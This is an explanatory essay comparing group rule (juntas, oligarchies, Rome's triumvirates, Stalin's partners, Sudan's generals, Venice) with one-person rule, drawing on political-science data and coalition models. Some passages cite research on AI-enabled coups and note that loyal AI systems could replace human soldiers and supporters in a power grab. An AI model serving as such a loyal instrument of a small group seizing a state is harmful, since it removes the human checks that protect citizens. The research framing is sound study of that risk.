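# Collective leadership, juntas and oligarchies compared with one-person rule

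## What distinguishes group rule from one-person rule

An autocracy is a state whose citizens do not choose their rulers in fair, competitive elections. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) classes roughly 40 percent of the world's countries as autocracies. In some of them, a single ruler decides and nobody around him can stop him. In others, a committee of party leaders, a council of generals or a royal family makes the main decisions together. Political thinkers have long asked whether such a group rules better or worse than one person and whether it can hold together, and historians and political scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence on both questions.

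Researchers who worry that advanced AI could help someone seize a state tend to mention one person and a small group together. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns of a coup by "a very small group, or just a single person". *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers to "a single person or small group", and Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* refers to "small groups or authoritarian leaders". Grouping the two is reasonable in a warning, since either outcome would shut almost everyone else out of power. It is less reasonable to assume that both would lead to the same results, because five people who can block one another may choose differently from one person. They may also fall out, or one of them may end up ruling alone.

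Personal rule, also called personalist rule, is autocracy in which one leader controls decisions, appointments and the security forces, and no colleague or body can reliably stop him. A ruling group is the few people who jointly make the highest decisions of a state or organisation. Collective leadership is rule by such a group when no member can decide major matters alone. A junta is a ruling group of military commanders, usually one from each service. Oligarchy is a broader term for rule by a closed minority, which can range from a handful of people to thousands, as with the nobles of Venice.

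Newspapers call almost any military government a junta, which blurs the difference between rule by several officers and rule by one. *Why we must understand civilian participation in military rule*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, contrasts collegial military governments with those in which one officer has taken personal control. Its collegial examples are Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and the Derg, the committee of officers that took over Ethiopia in 1974. Its personal ones are Augusto Pinochet's Chile and Idi Amin's Uganda. Both collegial examples need qualification. Brazil mostly had a succession of general-presidents, with an actual junta only for short periods, and within three years of the Derg's takeover one of its members, Mengistu Haile Mariam, had killed his main rivals and was ruling Ethiopia himself. This process, in which one member of a ruling group gains power over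 the rest, is called personalization.

### Deciders, supporters, vetoes and harshness

Much confusion about group rule comes from failing to separate four questions: how many people decide, how many supporters they need, whether anyone can veto the leader, and how harshly the regime treats its subjects.

It is hard to tell how many people make the decisions in a dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues point out that small elites in dictatorships usually settle things informally. Legislatures then ratify those decisions, and cabinet ministers may only carry them out. A country with a cabinet, a politburo and a parliament can therefore still be ruled by one person.

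The number of people who rule is separate from the number of supporters they need. The winning coalition is the supporters a ruler or ruling group needs to stay in office, and for a lone ruler it may be a few hundred officers and relatives or several million voters. Forethought's worry about AI is largely about the size of this coalition, because leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need human supporters for a coup. Power could then be held by one person or shared by several.

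A veto is the ability of one person or body to stop a decision the others want. Autocracies have no independent court to enforce a veto, so it depends on what colleagues could do to a leader who ignored them. Geddes and colleagues argue that in an army, many officers command armed men, so together they can credibly threaten to oust a general who stops consulting them. But the general benefits from consulting them only if they can also promise their support in return. Officers in a new, undisciplined or factional corps cannot promise this, because their juniors may ignore the bargain and launch a coup anyway. A military ruler with such an army therefore has less reason to consult anyone. The Turkish army was disciplined, and its high command planned the 1980 coup together and voted on it.

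So more people at the top need not mean more of a check. Kaire, in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022), builds a measure around this point, using data on 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. Kaire separates power-sharing, which is high when members of the elite hold real positions in the state, from cohesion, which falls as more distinct interests gain a place in the regime. The elite's capacity to act together against the leader is then:

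capacity = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

If a leader shares no power, the elite has no capacity to constrain the leader, however united it is. Kaire's example is North Korea, where one party holds most of the power that the leader does not, but the leader leaves it very little. If the leader shares plenty of power but the elite has little cohesion, its capacity is only middling, and the leader can play the factions off against one another. Miguel de la Madrid, president of Mexico in the 1980s, recalled that his power kept growing as the regime let in new political forces, because the old guard saw that he had other options. In Uzbekistan, ethnic conflict within the ruling coalition left its members too distrustful to unite while the leader gradually reduced their share of power.

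Kaire goes further and argues that a dictator is safer sharing power with many people than with a few. This follows from the formula only if larger groups find it harder to coordinate, a premise Kaire takes from the economist Mancur Olson. A large but disciplined party would be an exception. The narrower point still seems secure, and Strøm, Gates and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, in their data on the world's states from 1975 to 2010. They treat giving every group access to decisions as one purpose of sharing power, and restraining those who hold it as another.

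Group rule is not necessarily less harsh than one-person rule. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of regimes and economic growth, note that some of the most closed autocracies were relatively institutionalized, meaning that a party, army, council or legislature limited the leader, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Some regimes that still hold partly competitive elections have concentrated power heavily in one man, as in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Closed regimes are not necessarily violent, but violence does not closely track personal rule either. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, found that military strongmen and more constrained military governments were both more likely than civilian dictatorships to abuse human rights; officers who can overrule their leader may not want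 to stop him from using torture.

Five familiar regimes, placed roughly on all four scales, do not fall into any neat order:

| Regime | Who decided | Whose support they needed | Who could stop the leader | Harshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union after Stalin | A dozen or so party leaders, usually with one in front | Senior party, army and police officials | The other party leaders, acting together | Prison for dissent, but far less killing than under Stalin |
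| Argentina, 1976–83 | The commanders of the three services | The officer corps | The other services | Very high: the security forces killed thousands |
| Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) | A president, for six years | Party bosses, unions, and voters in elections the party managed | The party, and a ban on second terms | Moderate: mostly patronage, with episodes of killing |
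| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | One man | Relatives, the Ba'ath Party and the security services | Nobody, reliably | Extreme, including mass killing |
| Turkey under Erdoğan, after the failed coup of 2016 | One man and his advisers | About half the voters, his party and the police | Few officials; voters, in principle | Jailed opponents, but contested elections |

Argentina and Iraq differed completely in who could restrain the leader, but the security forces of both killed on a large scale. Saddam Hussein and Erdoğan both made decisions largely alone, but Erdoğan needed the support of about half the voters, while Saddam could rely on relatives, his party and the security services. Mexico is hard to classify because a president could dominate almost everything for six years but then had to leave office, so one man made the decisions at a time without the system becoming personal rule.

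### How scholars measure personal power

Researchers cannot observe a leader's power directly, so they infer it from things they can observe. The best-known scheme, which Barbara Geddes began in 1999, sorts regimes by who ultimately holds power. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, extended it in a data set covering 280 autocratic regimes, classified as personalist, military, party, monarchy or a hybrid of these. It defines a regime as a run of years in which the same group keeps control under the same basic rules. If one general on a military council pushes out another, the regime continues and keeps its label.

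If a regime keeps one label for its whole life, the label cannot show that a junta turned into one man's rule halfway through. The political scientist Milan Svolik made this objection. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, take up his further complaint that regime types overlap because each one tracks a different aspect of politics. For example, if a general governs through a party and dominates both the party and the army, it is not obvious which type his regime belongs to.

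Geddes, Wright and Frantz later produced a score that can change every year. It runs from 0 to 1 and rests on eight indicators. Four concern the party and civilian office:

- the leader makes access to office depend on personal loyalty;
- he created a new support party after taking power;
- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- that committee does not exist, or merely approves what he has decided.

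The other four concern armed force:

- he personally controls the security apparatus;
- he promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire;
- he creates a guard, paramilitary unit or new security force loyal to himself;
- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Item response theory, a method familiar from educational testing, combines these indicators into a single score. The indicators work like exam questions, which vary in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones, and the model uses them to estimate the leader's grip on power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda split the score into its components to see how leaders build that grip. Between 1950 and 2010, average scores rose quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty, and new dictators concentrated more on the armed forces than on the party. The median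 leader lasted only five years, so the later part of that curve reflects an unusual minority.

Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, used the same kind of model with different indicators: how many positions the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold political office, and how free he is from army or party constraints. Their measure runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 and gives less weight to control of the security forces. Their model also smooths a leader's scores across his years in office, which may hide a sudden grab for power.

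Other researchers have used different measures. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of retired autocrats, estimates a leader's power from how often books mention him compared with his country's other politicians. A newer online data set, also called *Personalism in Dictatorships*, codes 497 autocrats on eleven indicators, seven of which cover signs of a personality cult, such as statues, grandiose titles and portraits on banknotes. Statues are some evidence of power, but weak evidence of whether a leader's colleagues could overrule him.

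These measures agree only weakly. Blattman and colleagues compared six: the Geddes categories, the Geddes score, the measure by Sumner and Gandhi, an index of constraints on the executive from the Polity project, an index of "presidentialism" from the V-Dem project, and Witold Henisz's count of veto players. Among autocracies, the correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and most were around 0.2. By comparison, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 to 0.92. Even the two Geddes measures, which have the same three authors, correlate at only 0.43. The Geddes score and the Sumner and Gandhi measure correlate at about 0.125, despite having much the same purpose.

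Some of this disagreement may be an artefact, because Blattman and colleagues turn each measure into a yes-or-no label, and a leader near the cut-off can land on either side. But the measures also disagree about some very prominent rulers. All six roughly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, differing slightly on when it became so and when it stopped. They split on China under Mao and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Even the two Geddes measures disagree about Iran. The split on Mao is surprising, since most people would offer him as a model of one-man rule. A likely reason is that he also led a large party with its own committees and congresses, and a coder who gives weight to the existence of such bodies will classify him differently from one who asks whether they ever stopped him. Two of the six measures have no data on the Soviet Union, the standard example of collective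 leadership after a dictator's death.

### The "individual or small elite"

The definition of personalist rule that Blattman and colleagues use can mislead anyone comparing one ruler with several, because it covers both. They describe personalist rule as power concentrated in "an individual or small elite", and later as decision-making by a small group, "often organized around a single person". This suits their purpose, which is to separate autocracies where an institution restrains the people at the top from those where none does. Their institutionalized regimes have a ruling party, a corporate military structure or a legislature that checks a monarch.

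By this definition, a regime is "personalist" if its rulers are unchecked, however many there are. Three generals who answer to no party, legislature or wider officer corps belong in the same class as Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire alone for three decades. A Mexican president belongs in the opposite class because his party restrained him. The paper's findings about growth therefore compare unchecked rule with checked rule, not one-person rule with group rule.

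The indicators complicate this further, because some of them do focus on an individual. Geddes, Wright and Frantz ask what the leader controls, and Sumner and Gandhi ask how many posts the ruler holds. Henisz instead counts the branches of government that can block a change of policy. A junta governing without a legislature would probably score zero on that count, even if the navy regularly blocked the army. About three-quarters of the autocratic observations in the sample score zero, and among these the count cannot distinguish a strongman from a council whose members restrain one another.

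A fair test of group rule would compare regimes that are equally free of outside checks but have different numbers of people at the top, and would record whether those people could stop each other. None of the six measures isolates group rule in this way, so much of the evidence has to come from the histories of particular ruling groups, where minutes, memoirs and letters sometimes record who overruled whom.

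## Why ruling groups of two or three often break up

Aristotle thought oligarchies less secure than democracies, because oligarchs can fall out with one another as well as with the people. Such quarrels are easiest to follow in very small groups, where each member usually brings an army, a party machine or a fortune of his own. Two Roman triumvirates, the partnership that followed Lenin in the Soviet Union and the two generals who took over Sudan in 2019 all broke up, and three of the four ended in civil war. These groups are famous partly because they collapsed, so they don't show how often small groups fail, but they are more useful for working out why and for checking two theories about it.

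### Rome's two triumvirates

In 60 BC Julius Caesar, Pompey and Marcus Crassus made a private pact to back one another in Roman politics. They held no joint office, and the Senate and the elections continued to function. Pompey had the loyalty of the veterans he had led in the East. Crassus had an enormous fortune and many politicians in his debt. Caesar, at first the junior partner, had a popular following and the consulship for 59. By 55 each also had, or had been promised, a province with an army: Caesar in Gaul, Pompey in Spain and Crassus in Syria.

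Crassus led his army against the Parthians, who killed him near Carrhae in 53. Pompey then gradually sided with the senators who wanted to end Caesar's command, and neither he nor Caesar would disarm first. In December 50 the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that both should give up their armies, but one of the consuls ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend the state. Caesar crossed into Italy a few weeks later, defeated Pompey in 48 and ruled alone until a group of senators murdered him in 44.

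The second triumvirate was more formal than the first. Octavian, Caesar's heir, met Mark Antony and Marcus Lepidus near Bologna in November 43 BC, and a law then gave them joint power for five years. Antony was the most experienced general and had the support of many of Caesar's veterans. Octavian had Caesar's name and several legions, and Lepidus had the army with which he governed parts of Gaul and Spain.

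Octavian, Antony and Lepidus needed money to pay their soldiers, and they had old enemies, so they published lists, called proscriptions, of men whom anyone could kill for a reward and whose property the state would seize. Appian, a Greek historian writing two centuries later, counted about 300 senators and 2,000 members of the wealthy order below them; other ancient figures are lower. By Plutarch's account, the three men haggled over the names. Octavian gave up Cicero, whom Antony hated, while Antony gave up an uncle and Lepidus a brother. Each man could apparently have saved people by refusing his consent, but traded it for a killing he wanted. If members of a ruling group can trade their vetoes in this way, the vetoes do little to protect people outside the group.

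After the triumvirs beat Caesar's assassins in 42 BC, they divided the empire. Antony took the East, Octavian took most of the West, and Lepidus eventually got Africa. In 36 BC Lepidus brought his army to Sicily to help Octavian against a rebel fleet, took over the rebels' surrendered legions and claimed the island for himself. Octavian walked into his camp and persuaded the soldiers to change sides. He let Lepidus live and keep his priesthood, but kept him in supervised retirement for the rest of his life. Octavian and Antony were at war by 32 BC, and Octavian's victory at Actium in 31 BC left him without a rival.

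### Stalin and his partners

Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev formed an alliance in 1923, while Lenin was ill, mainly to keep Leon Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Trotsky ran the Red Army. Zinoviev controlled the party in Petrograd, soon renamed Leningrad, and Kamenev controlled it in Moscow. Stalin was General Secretary, and Rees writes in *Leaders and Their Institutions* that from 1922 Stalin effectively controlled the two central offices that handled party appointments. The Politburo, the party's top committee, met every week, but Trotsky complained repeatedly that Stalin and his allies settled the important questions beforehand.

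Trotsky lost his army post in January 1925, and by the end of that year the three partners had split. Kamenev told the party congress in December that Stalin, the General Secretary, had acquired near-dictatorial powers, and the delegates shouted him down. He and Zinoviev then joined Trotsky. Stalin, now allied with Nikolai Bukharin and his friends, drove all three out of the party in late 1927. He then turned on Bukharin's group. Rees writes that Stalin outmanoeuvred them in the Politburo in 1928 by giving casting votes to members of the party's disciplinary commission, and in 1929 he defeated them.

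Historians often date Stalin's sole rule from that year, but that may be slightly early. Rees thinks the Politburo remained influential until 1932, although Stalin was already far more than first among equals. The Politburo met 47 times in 1932, 24 times in 1933, nine times in 1936 and only twice in 1940.

### Sudan's two generals

Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan for three decades, built up a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), partly as a counterweight to his own army. In April 2019, during mass protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army became head of the new ruling council, and the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, became his deputy. Burhan had tanks and aircraft, while Hemedti had tens of thousands of mobile fighters and his own income from gold. From August 2019 they shared office with civilians,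 whom they pushed out in a second coup in October 2021.

A December 2022 agreement to restore civilian government required the RSF to merge into the army. Burhan's side wanted the merger done in two years and Hemedti wanted ten, and they also disagreed about who would command the merged force. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side blamed the other for starting it.

The war has since driven more than ten million people from their homes. In 2025 the army won back Khartoum, while the RSF finished conquering Darfur's main cities and set up a rival government. By mid-2026, El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, had been under "siege-like conditions" for 18 months, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline April-June 2026* (2026). On 6 October Burhan again ruled out negotiations with the RSF, while Washington pressed for a 90-day humanitarian truce, according to allAfrica's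 *Sudan* (2026). The army also wants the RSF to leave the cities it holds, a demand that The Jerusalem Post's *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan army says* describes as a repeated obstacle to peace efforts. As in Rome in 50 BC, each commander would risk a great deal by disarming first.

### Why three can hold when two cannot

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), later published as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, presents a simple model of this problem. In the model, each member of a ruling group has some amount of power, meaning whatever decides who would win a fight. Any subgroup with more total power than the other members can expel them. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member wants a smaller group as long as he is still in it. But nobody can make a binding promise, so members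 who expel a colleague together may then turn on one another, and they all know this in advance.

Whether a group is stable depends on whether the smaller groups inside it would be stable. A single ruler is stable by definition, since nobody is left to expel him. A larger group is stable if no smaller stable group within it has more power than the remaining members combined.

A ruling pair is almost always unstable. Unless the two are exactly equal in power, the stronger can expel the weaker, who has nobody to turn to.

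Suppose instead that there are three members, with power 3, 4 and 5. The strongest cannot act alone, because the other two have 7 between them. Any two could expel the third, but one of the two would regret it:

| Pair | Whom they could expel | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5, by 7 to 5 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4, by 8 to 4 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3, by 9 to 3 | 5 expels 4 |

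The weaker member of each possible pair expects this and refuses to join, so no pair forms and all three stay. They do not need to like or trust one another, because the member with 4 protects the member with 3 only to avoid being removed next.

This works as long as the strongest has less power than the other two combined. If his power grew from 5 to 6, he would get a larger share of the spoils but still could not expel anyone. If it grew to 8, he would outweigh the other two together and could rule alone. As his power grew, his colleagues' position would hardly change for a while and then collapse.

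In larger groups, the most powerful member is not always the safest. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) adds a fourth member with power 10 to the original three. He is twice as strong as anyone else, but the other three expel him because they have a combined power of 12 and can trust one another once he is gone. Acemoglu and his co-authors likened this to the removal of the police chief Lavrenti Beria after Stalin's death in 1953.

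Size also affects whether a ruling group lasts. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, note that a group of nearly equal members is stable only if it has one, three, seven, fifteen or some other number that is one less than a power of two. A group of four is unstable because any three members can expel the fourth and then form a stable group. A group of seven is stable because an expulsion would take at least four members, and the remaining group of four, five or six would itself break up. This is a poor guide to choosing the size of a real ruling group, since its members are rarely close to equal.

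By the same reasoning, Acemoglu and colleagues expected three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones. They seem to be, but this is weak evidence for the model, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and each service wants a seat.

The death of Crassus is a better test because it reduced the group from three to two without either survivor having planned it. While he lived, Caesar and Pompey each had to wonder whose side he would take in a quarrel. Within four years of his death they were at war, as the model predicts. But other things had also changed. Caesar had gone to Gaul with four legions and had about ten by 50 BC. His family tie to Pompey had ended in 54 BC, when his daughter Julia, who was Pompey's wife, died. Pompey also had allies in the Senate who were never part of the pact. Crassus's death probably contributed to the war, but it is unclear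 how much.

Lepidus's removal fits the model less well. Octavian did not outweigh Lepidus and Antony combined, and Antony had good reason to defend Lepidus, whose fall would leave him alone with Octavian. But Antony was far away, fighting the Parthians, and could do little except complain afterwards that Octavian had kept Lepidus's army and provinces for himself. In the model, each member's strength is a single number that applies everywhere. In Sicily that summer, only the legions on the island mattered, and most of Lepidus's were willing to follow Octavian. The model fits the next stage better, since Octavian and Antony were at war about four years later.

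Sudan also shows how fragile pairs are, and it suggests why people might create one anyway. When Hemedti helped push out the civilians in 2021, he left himself sharing power with only a rival who commanded the national army. In February 2023 he publicly called the coup a mistake. The civilians had few weapons, however, so they had probably never restrained the two generals as a third commander would have. And in the model the stronger member wins at once and without losses, whereas neither general had defeated the other after more than three years of war. Fear of such a war may keep some pairs together for a time.

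Stalin's partnership is the hardest of the four to explain with this model. At first it resembles the four-member example, with three lesser figures combining against Trotsky, the most famous one. Under the model, the three should then have been safe with one another, but they split within a year of Trotsky's losing the army. The model treats each member's power as fixed, whereas Stalin kept gaining power throughout.

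There is also evidence that most elites do not fight until one man has everything. Egorov and Sonin cite studies of governments in sub-Saharan Africa and factions in China as evidence against winner-take-all politics. One study found that African ruling coalitions were fairly large and shared posts among ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This is consistent with the model, in which a stable group need not be the smallest possible one. However, these studies cover cabinets and party factions, whose members mostly lack the private armies that Antony and Hemedti had.

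### How one member outgrows the others

Colleagues often remove a leader who threatens them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and determined how 303 of them fell. Insiders, meaning members of the leader's inner circle, government or security forces, removed 205 of these, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

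These figures leave out leaders who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the period broke official rules or conventions. If the two counts cover the same cases, insiders forced out a little under half of all departing autocrats. That share is still large enough to raise the question of how any leader overcomes his colleagues.

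Svolik first set out his answer in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. It begins with a leader who needs allies to govern and has promised to share power with them. They can hold him to that promise only by threatening to overthrow him. He can use his position to take a little more power than they agreed, for instance by filling a post with a follower of his own. His colleagues may not find out, or may be unable to tell whether he is grabbing power or just doing his job. If they do suspect him, they must decide whether to rebel without knowing whether a rebellion would succeed.

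Colleagues may let a small step pass because fighting it puts all their remaining power at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a colleague has 20 units of power and the leader takes 1. A successful plot would win that unit back, but if the plot failed he would lose the other 19. If he considers only this step, he should join the plot only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If the leader had taken 10 units at once, a chance just above 50 percent would be enough. A colleague who knew that more steps were coming would fight sooner, but he can seldom be sure that they are.

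Each power grab that goes unpunished makes the leader stronger, so a later plot against him is less likely to succeed and the next grab is safer. Eventually the threat of rebellion stops being credible. Svolik calls a leader who has reached this point an established autocrat, and one whose allies can still check him, if imperfectly, a contested autocrat. He describes becoming established as "both possible and unlikely", since the leader must get away with several power grabs in a row and most attempts presumably fail. Ruling councils with regular meetings and clear rules make power grabs easier to notice, but they help only if the members could still remove the leader. A leader who could replace human soldiers with loyal AI systems might become established sooner.

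Colleagues should rarely overthrow an established autocrat, and Svolik points out that a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. This argument risks being circular, because if the best evidence that a leader was established is that his colleagues never overthrew him, the theory cannot be wrong about him. The drop in Politburo meetings after 1932 is better evidence in Stalin's case, because it shows his colleagues losing their say while he was still alive.

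Stalin, Svolik's leading example, fits the sequence of steps but fits the part about secrecy much less well. Trotsky complained from 1923 that decisions were being settled in advance, and Kamenev denounced Stalin in front of a whole congress. In 1924 the party leadership heard Lenin's advice, dictated before his death, to remove Stalin as General Secretary. They could have done so by a vote, at far less risk than a coup, but Zinoviev and Kamenev defended him because they still feared Trotsky more.

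Stalin's rivals could see what he was doing, but they became alarmed at different times. Trotsky protested while Zinoviev and Kamenev were Stalin's allies, and when they protested, Bukharin was allied with Stalin. By July 1928, when Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev and compared Stalin to Genghis Khan, Bukharin had already helped expel the people who might have joined him against Stalin. Better information about the leader's actions would not have solved this coordination problem.

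Stalin may also have started from a stronger position than is usually assumed. Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, quotes a description of him as "an obscure associate of more radiant revolutionaries", but Rees, using archives that opened in the 1990s, argues that well-informed people already considered him the favourite to succeed Lenin. If so, he had less power left to gain, and Zinoviev and Kamenev had misjudged his strength from the beginning.

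The other three groups show less of this gradual rise. Caesar's army grew for nearly a decade, but in full view, and Pompey and the Senate fought him over it. Octavian removed Lepidus in a single open move. In Sudan, the merger would have immediately taken away the force that let Hemedti refuse Burhan's demands. Svolik would expect an ally to resist such a large and visible loss with arms, regardless of who fired first.

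Caesar's assassination also fits the theory poorly, but for a different reason. By early 44 BC he was dictator for life and had beaten every army sent against him, so he had surely passed any reasonable threshold. Yet the conspirators who killed him included Decimus Brutus and Gaius Trebonius, two of his former commanders in Gaul.

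## Venice and the rules that bound its doges

Group rule lasted far longer in Venice than under Rome's triumvirs or Stalin and his partners. The city's nobles governed together from 1297 until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. The doge, the elected head of state, held office for life, but no doge made himself sole ruler in those five centuries.

### Who governed Venice

Venice's early doges were much closer to monarchs than later ones. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and that most came from three dynasties. In 1032 the silk merchant Domenico Flabanico became doge after a revolt, and from then on doges could not name their successors. In 1172 a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading merchants took the chance to set up an elected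 assembly, the Great Council.

The Great Council averaged about 415 members between 1261 and 1296. Families that had recently grown rich from trade kept winning seats, and some of the oldest families were losing theirs. In February 1297 the council changed its rules. Recent members could keep their seats with the backing of only 12 men on a smaller council, the Forty, while newcomers faced much higher barriers. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had sat before him. Historians call this change the Serrata, or closure.

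The closure made the council bigger, because the old families let in 107 others, many of which might otherwise have caused trouble. By 1323 it had about 950 members, and it later grew to more than 2,000. Almost every adult nobleman had a seat, so these figures are a rough count of Venice's rulers. The city had perhaps 100,000 people at the time of the closure.

Nearly a thousand men could not run a government from day to day, so they elected smaller bodies. The Senate dealt with trade, war and diplomacy. The doge, six councillors and the three heads of the Forty formed the Signoria. A few dozen men therefore made most of the important decisions, but the wider nobility regularly chose their replacements.

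### Limits on the doge

A doge presided over the main councils and stayed in office while his colleagues changed, so an able one could have considerable influence. But on taking office he swore an oath that listed things he could not do, such as seize state property or judge a case against himself. Whenever a doge died, the Great Council elected five correctors to propose changes to the oath before his successor took it.

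Giovanni Florio (Ateneo Veneto, 2025) follows one clause of the doge's oath over three centuries. From the late 1300s, the clause barred the doge from leaving the area around the lagoon without the councils' consent. In 1501, after the death of Agostino Barbarigo, whom many nobles thought too princely, the Great Council added a fine of 1,000 ducats. In 1597 it let Marino Grimani stay outside the city three or four times a year, but soon after he died in December 1605 it ruled that this had been an exception. In 1688 the nobles elected Francesco Morosini while he was commanding the fleet against the Ottomans, and in 1693 the Senate gave him the command again. He died a few months later, and the Great Council promptly banned doges from commanding the fleet.

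These episodes suggest why doges did not build up power in the gradual way Svolik describes. A doge could win an exception for himself, but the nobles could revoke it after he died, when there was no doge to object.

The six councillors limited a doge during his lifetime. The Great Council elected them, and he had to consult them on all important decisions. By 1192, according to a historian whom Puga and Trefler quote, he could do almost nothing without their approval. They could also meet without him.

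The councillors and most other senior officials served for a year or less and usually had to wait before holding the same post again. The six "great sages" who prepared the government's business, for example, served for six months and then had to wait another six. These limits made it hard for a noble to turn a post into a personal power base, but they did less to spread power, because leading nobles often moved straight from one high post to another.

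The Council of Ten dealt with threats to the state, including threats from nobles. The republic created it in July 1310, a few weeks after Bajamonte Tiepolo, Marco Querini and other nobles had tried to take the city by force. It began as a temporary body to hunt down the rebels' supporters but became permanent. In 1319 it set up its own police force. Its members served one-year terms, although Puga and Trefler report that as few as 20 families controlled it in the fourteenth century. From 1501 each doge had to swear a further oath before the Ten every year.

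The 1501 reforms also created a body of inquisitors to examine each doge's conduct after his death. According to History Walks Venice, a website about the city's past, they went through the dead doge's papers and made his family pay for any irregularities. A doge who wanted to leave money to his heirs therefore had a reason to keep to his oath even in his last years.

Nobles also tended to choose old men. *Long Live the King?*, a working paper on Venetian elections, argues that they used a candidate's life expectancy as an informal term limit, which, unlike a legal one, a powerful doge could not abolish. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) reports that the 75 doges elected from 1268 on served for a median of six years, compared with 11 for the 43 before them.

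### How the nobles elected a doge

From 1268 the nobles elected each doge in ten rounds. Only members of the Great Council aged 30 or over took part, and no group of electors could include two men from the same family.

| Round | Method | Number chosen | Votes each man needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
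| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

In rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9, a small group nominated nobles for a larger one and voted on each of them. In the last round, the 41 electors voted for or against each candidate, approving as many as they liked, until someone had 25 votes. From 1328, a boy drew the lots. A member of the government prayed at St Mark's on election day and picked the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and had him wait outside.

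Italian cities used lots mainly to weaken factions, according to *Why lot* (2017). In Venice, nobody could know in advance who would be among the 41 electors, so a rich candidate could not tell whom to bribe. He could still try to bribe a large part of the Great Council, and Mowbray and Gollmann modelled how well this would have worked. They assume two factions, each loyal to one candidate, and find that the result depends heavily on the nine men left after round 2. A faction with seven of the nine can fill the next group with its own supporters, and it is certain to win if it has at least 43 members in all. Its chance of winning is about 80 percent with six of the nine, 61 percent with five, 39 percent with four and 20 percent with three. With fewer than three, it loses if the other faction is large enough.

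On these odds, a faction with a third of a large electorate would win about 23 percent of the time, whereas under simple majority rule it would always lose. A candidate who had bribed just over half the nobles would be sure to win under majority rule but would have only about an even chance in Venice. Even with two-thirds of them, he would lose almost a quarter of the time. The procedure was therefore better than majority rule at stopping someone who could buy most of the nobility, but worse at stopping someone who could buy only a third of it.

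The procedure also pushed factions to bargain. If neither had seven of the nine electors, they had to agree on the next group. With 480 voters, roughly the number in 1268, such a split was more likely than not if the smaller faction had at least 138 members, or 29 percent.

Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, separates the effects of selection by lot from those of the high voting thresholds. A high threshold forces the majority to negotiate with any minority big enough to block it, but does nothing for smaller ones. It also makes a few bribes very valuable to a faction just short of the threshold. Selection by lot gives even fairly small minorities a chance and makes a few extra supporters less decisive. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that the 25-vote threshold also prevented voting cycles, in which electors prefer A to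 B, B to C and C to A. But their result assumes many voters with fairly similar preferences, and Venice had only 41 electors.

Venice probably did not need all ten rounds, since Mowbray and Gollmann got almost identical results with seven. They suggest that the long ritual was useful because it let the nobles show one another that they took the election seriously and would accept the winner. It still left room for tactical voting. In 1423 Francesco Foscari jumped from 17 votes to 26 between the ninth and tenth ballots. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a man nobody wanted, which tempted others to vote for Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him themselves. He served for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

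This procedure's contribution to Venice's stability is easy to overstate. Only two of the 75 doges elected under it came from the previous doge's family, but family succession had already become rare after the eleventh-century reforms. Genoa's nobles adopted their own complex system of lots and votes in 1528, and Molinari (2023) finds in *Much ado about nothing* that it was too biased to bring peace among them.

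### Marino Faliero's plot

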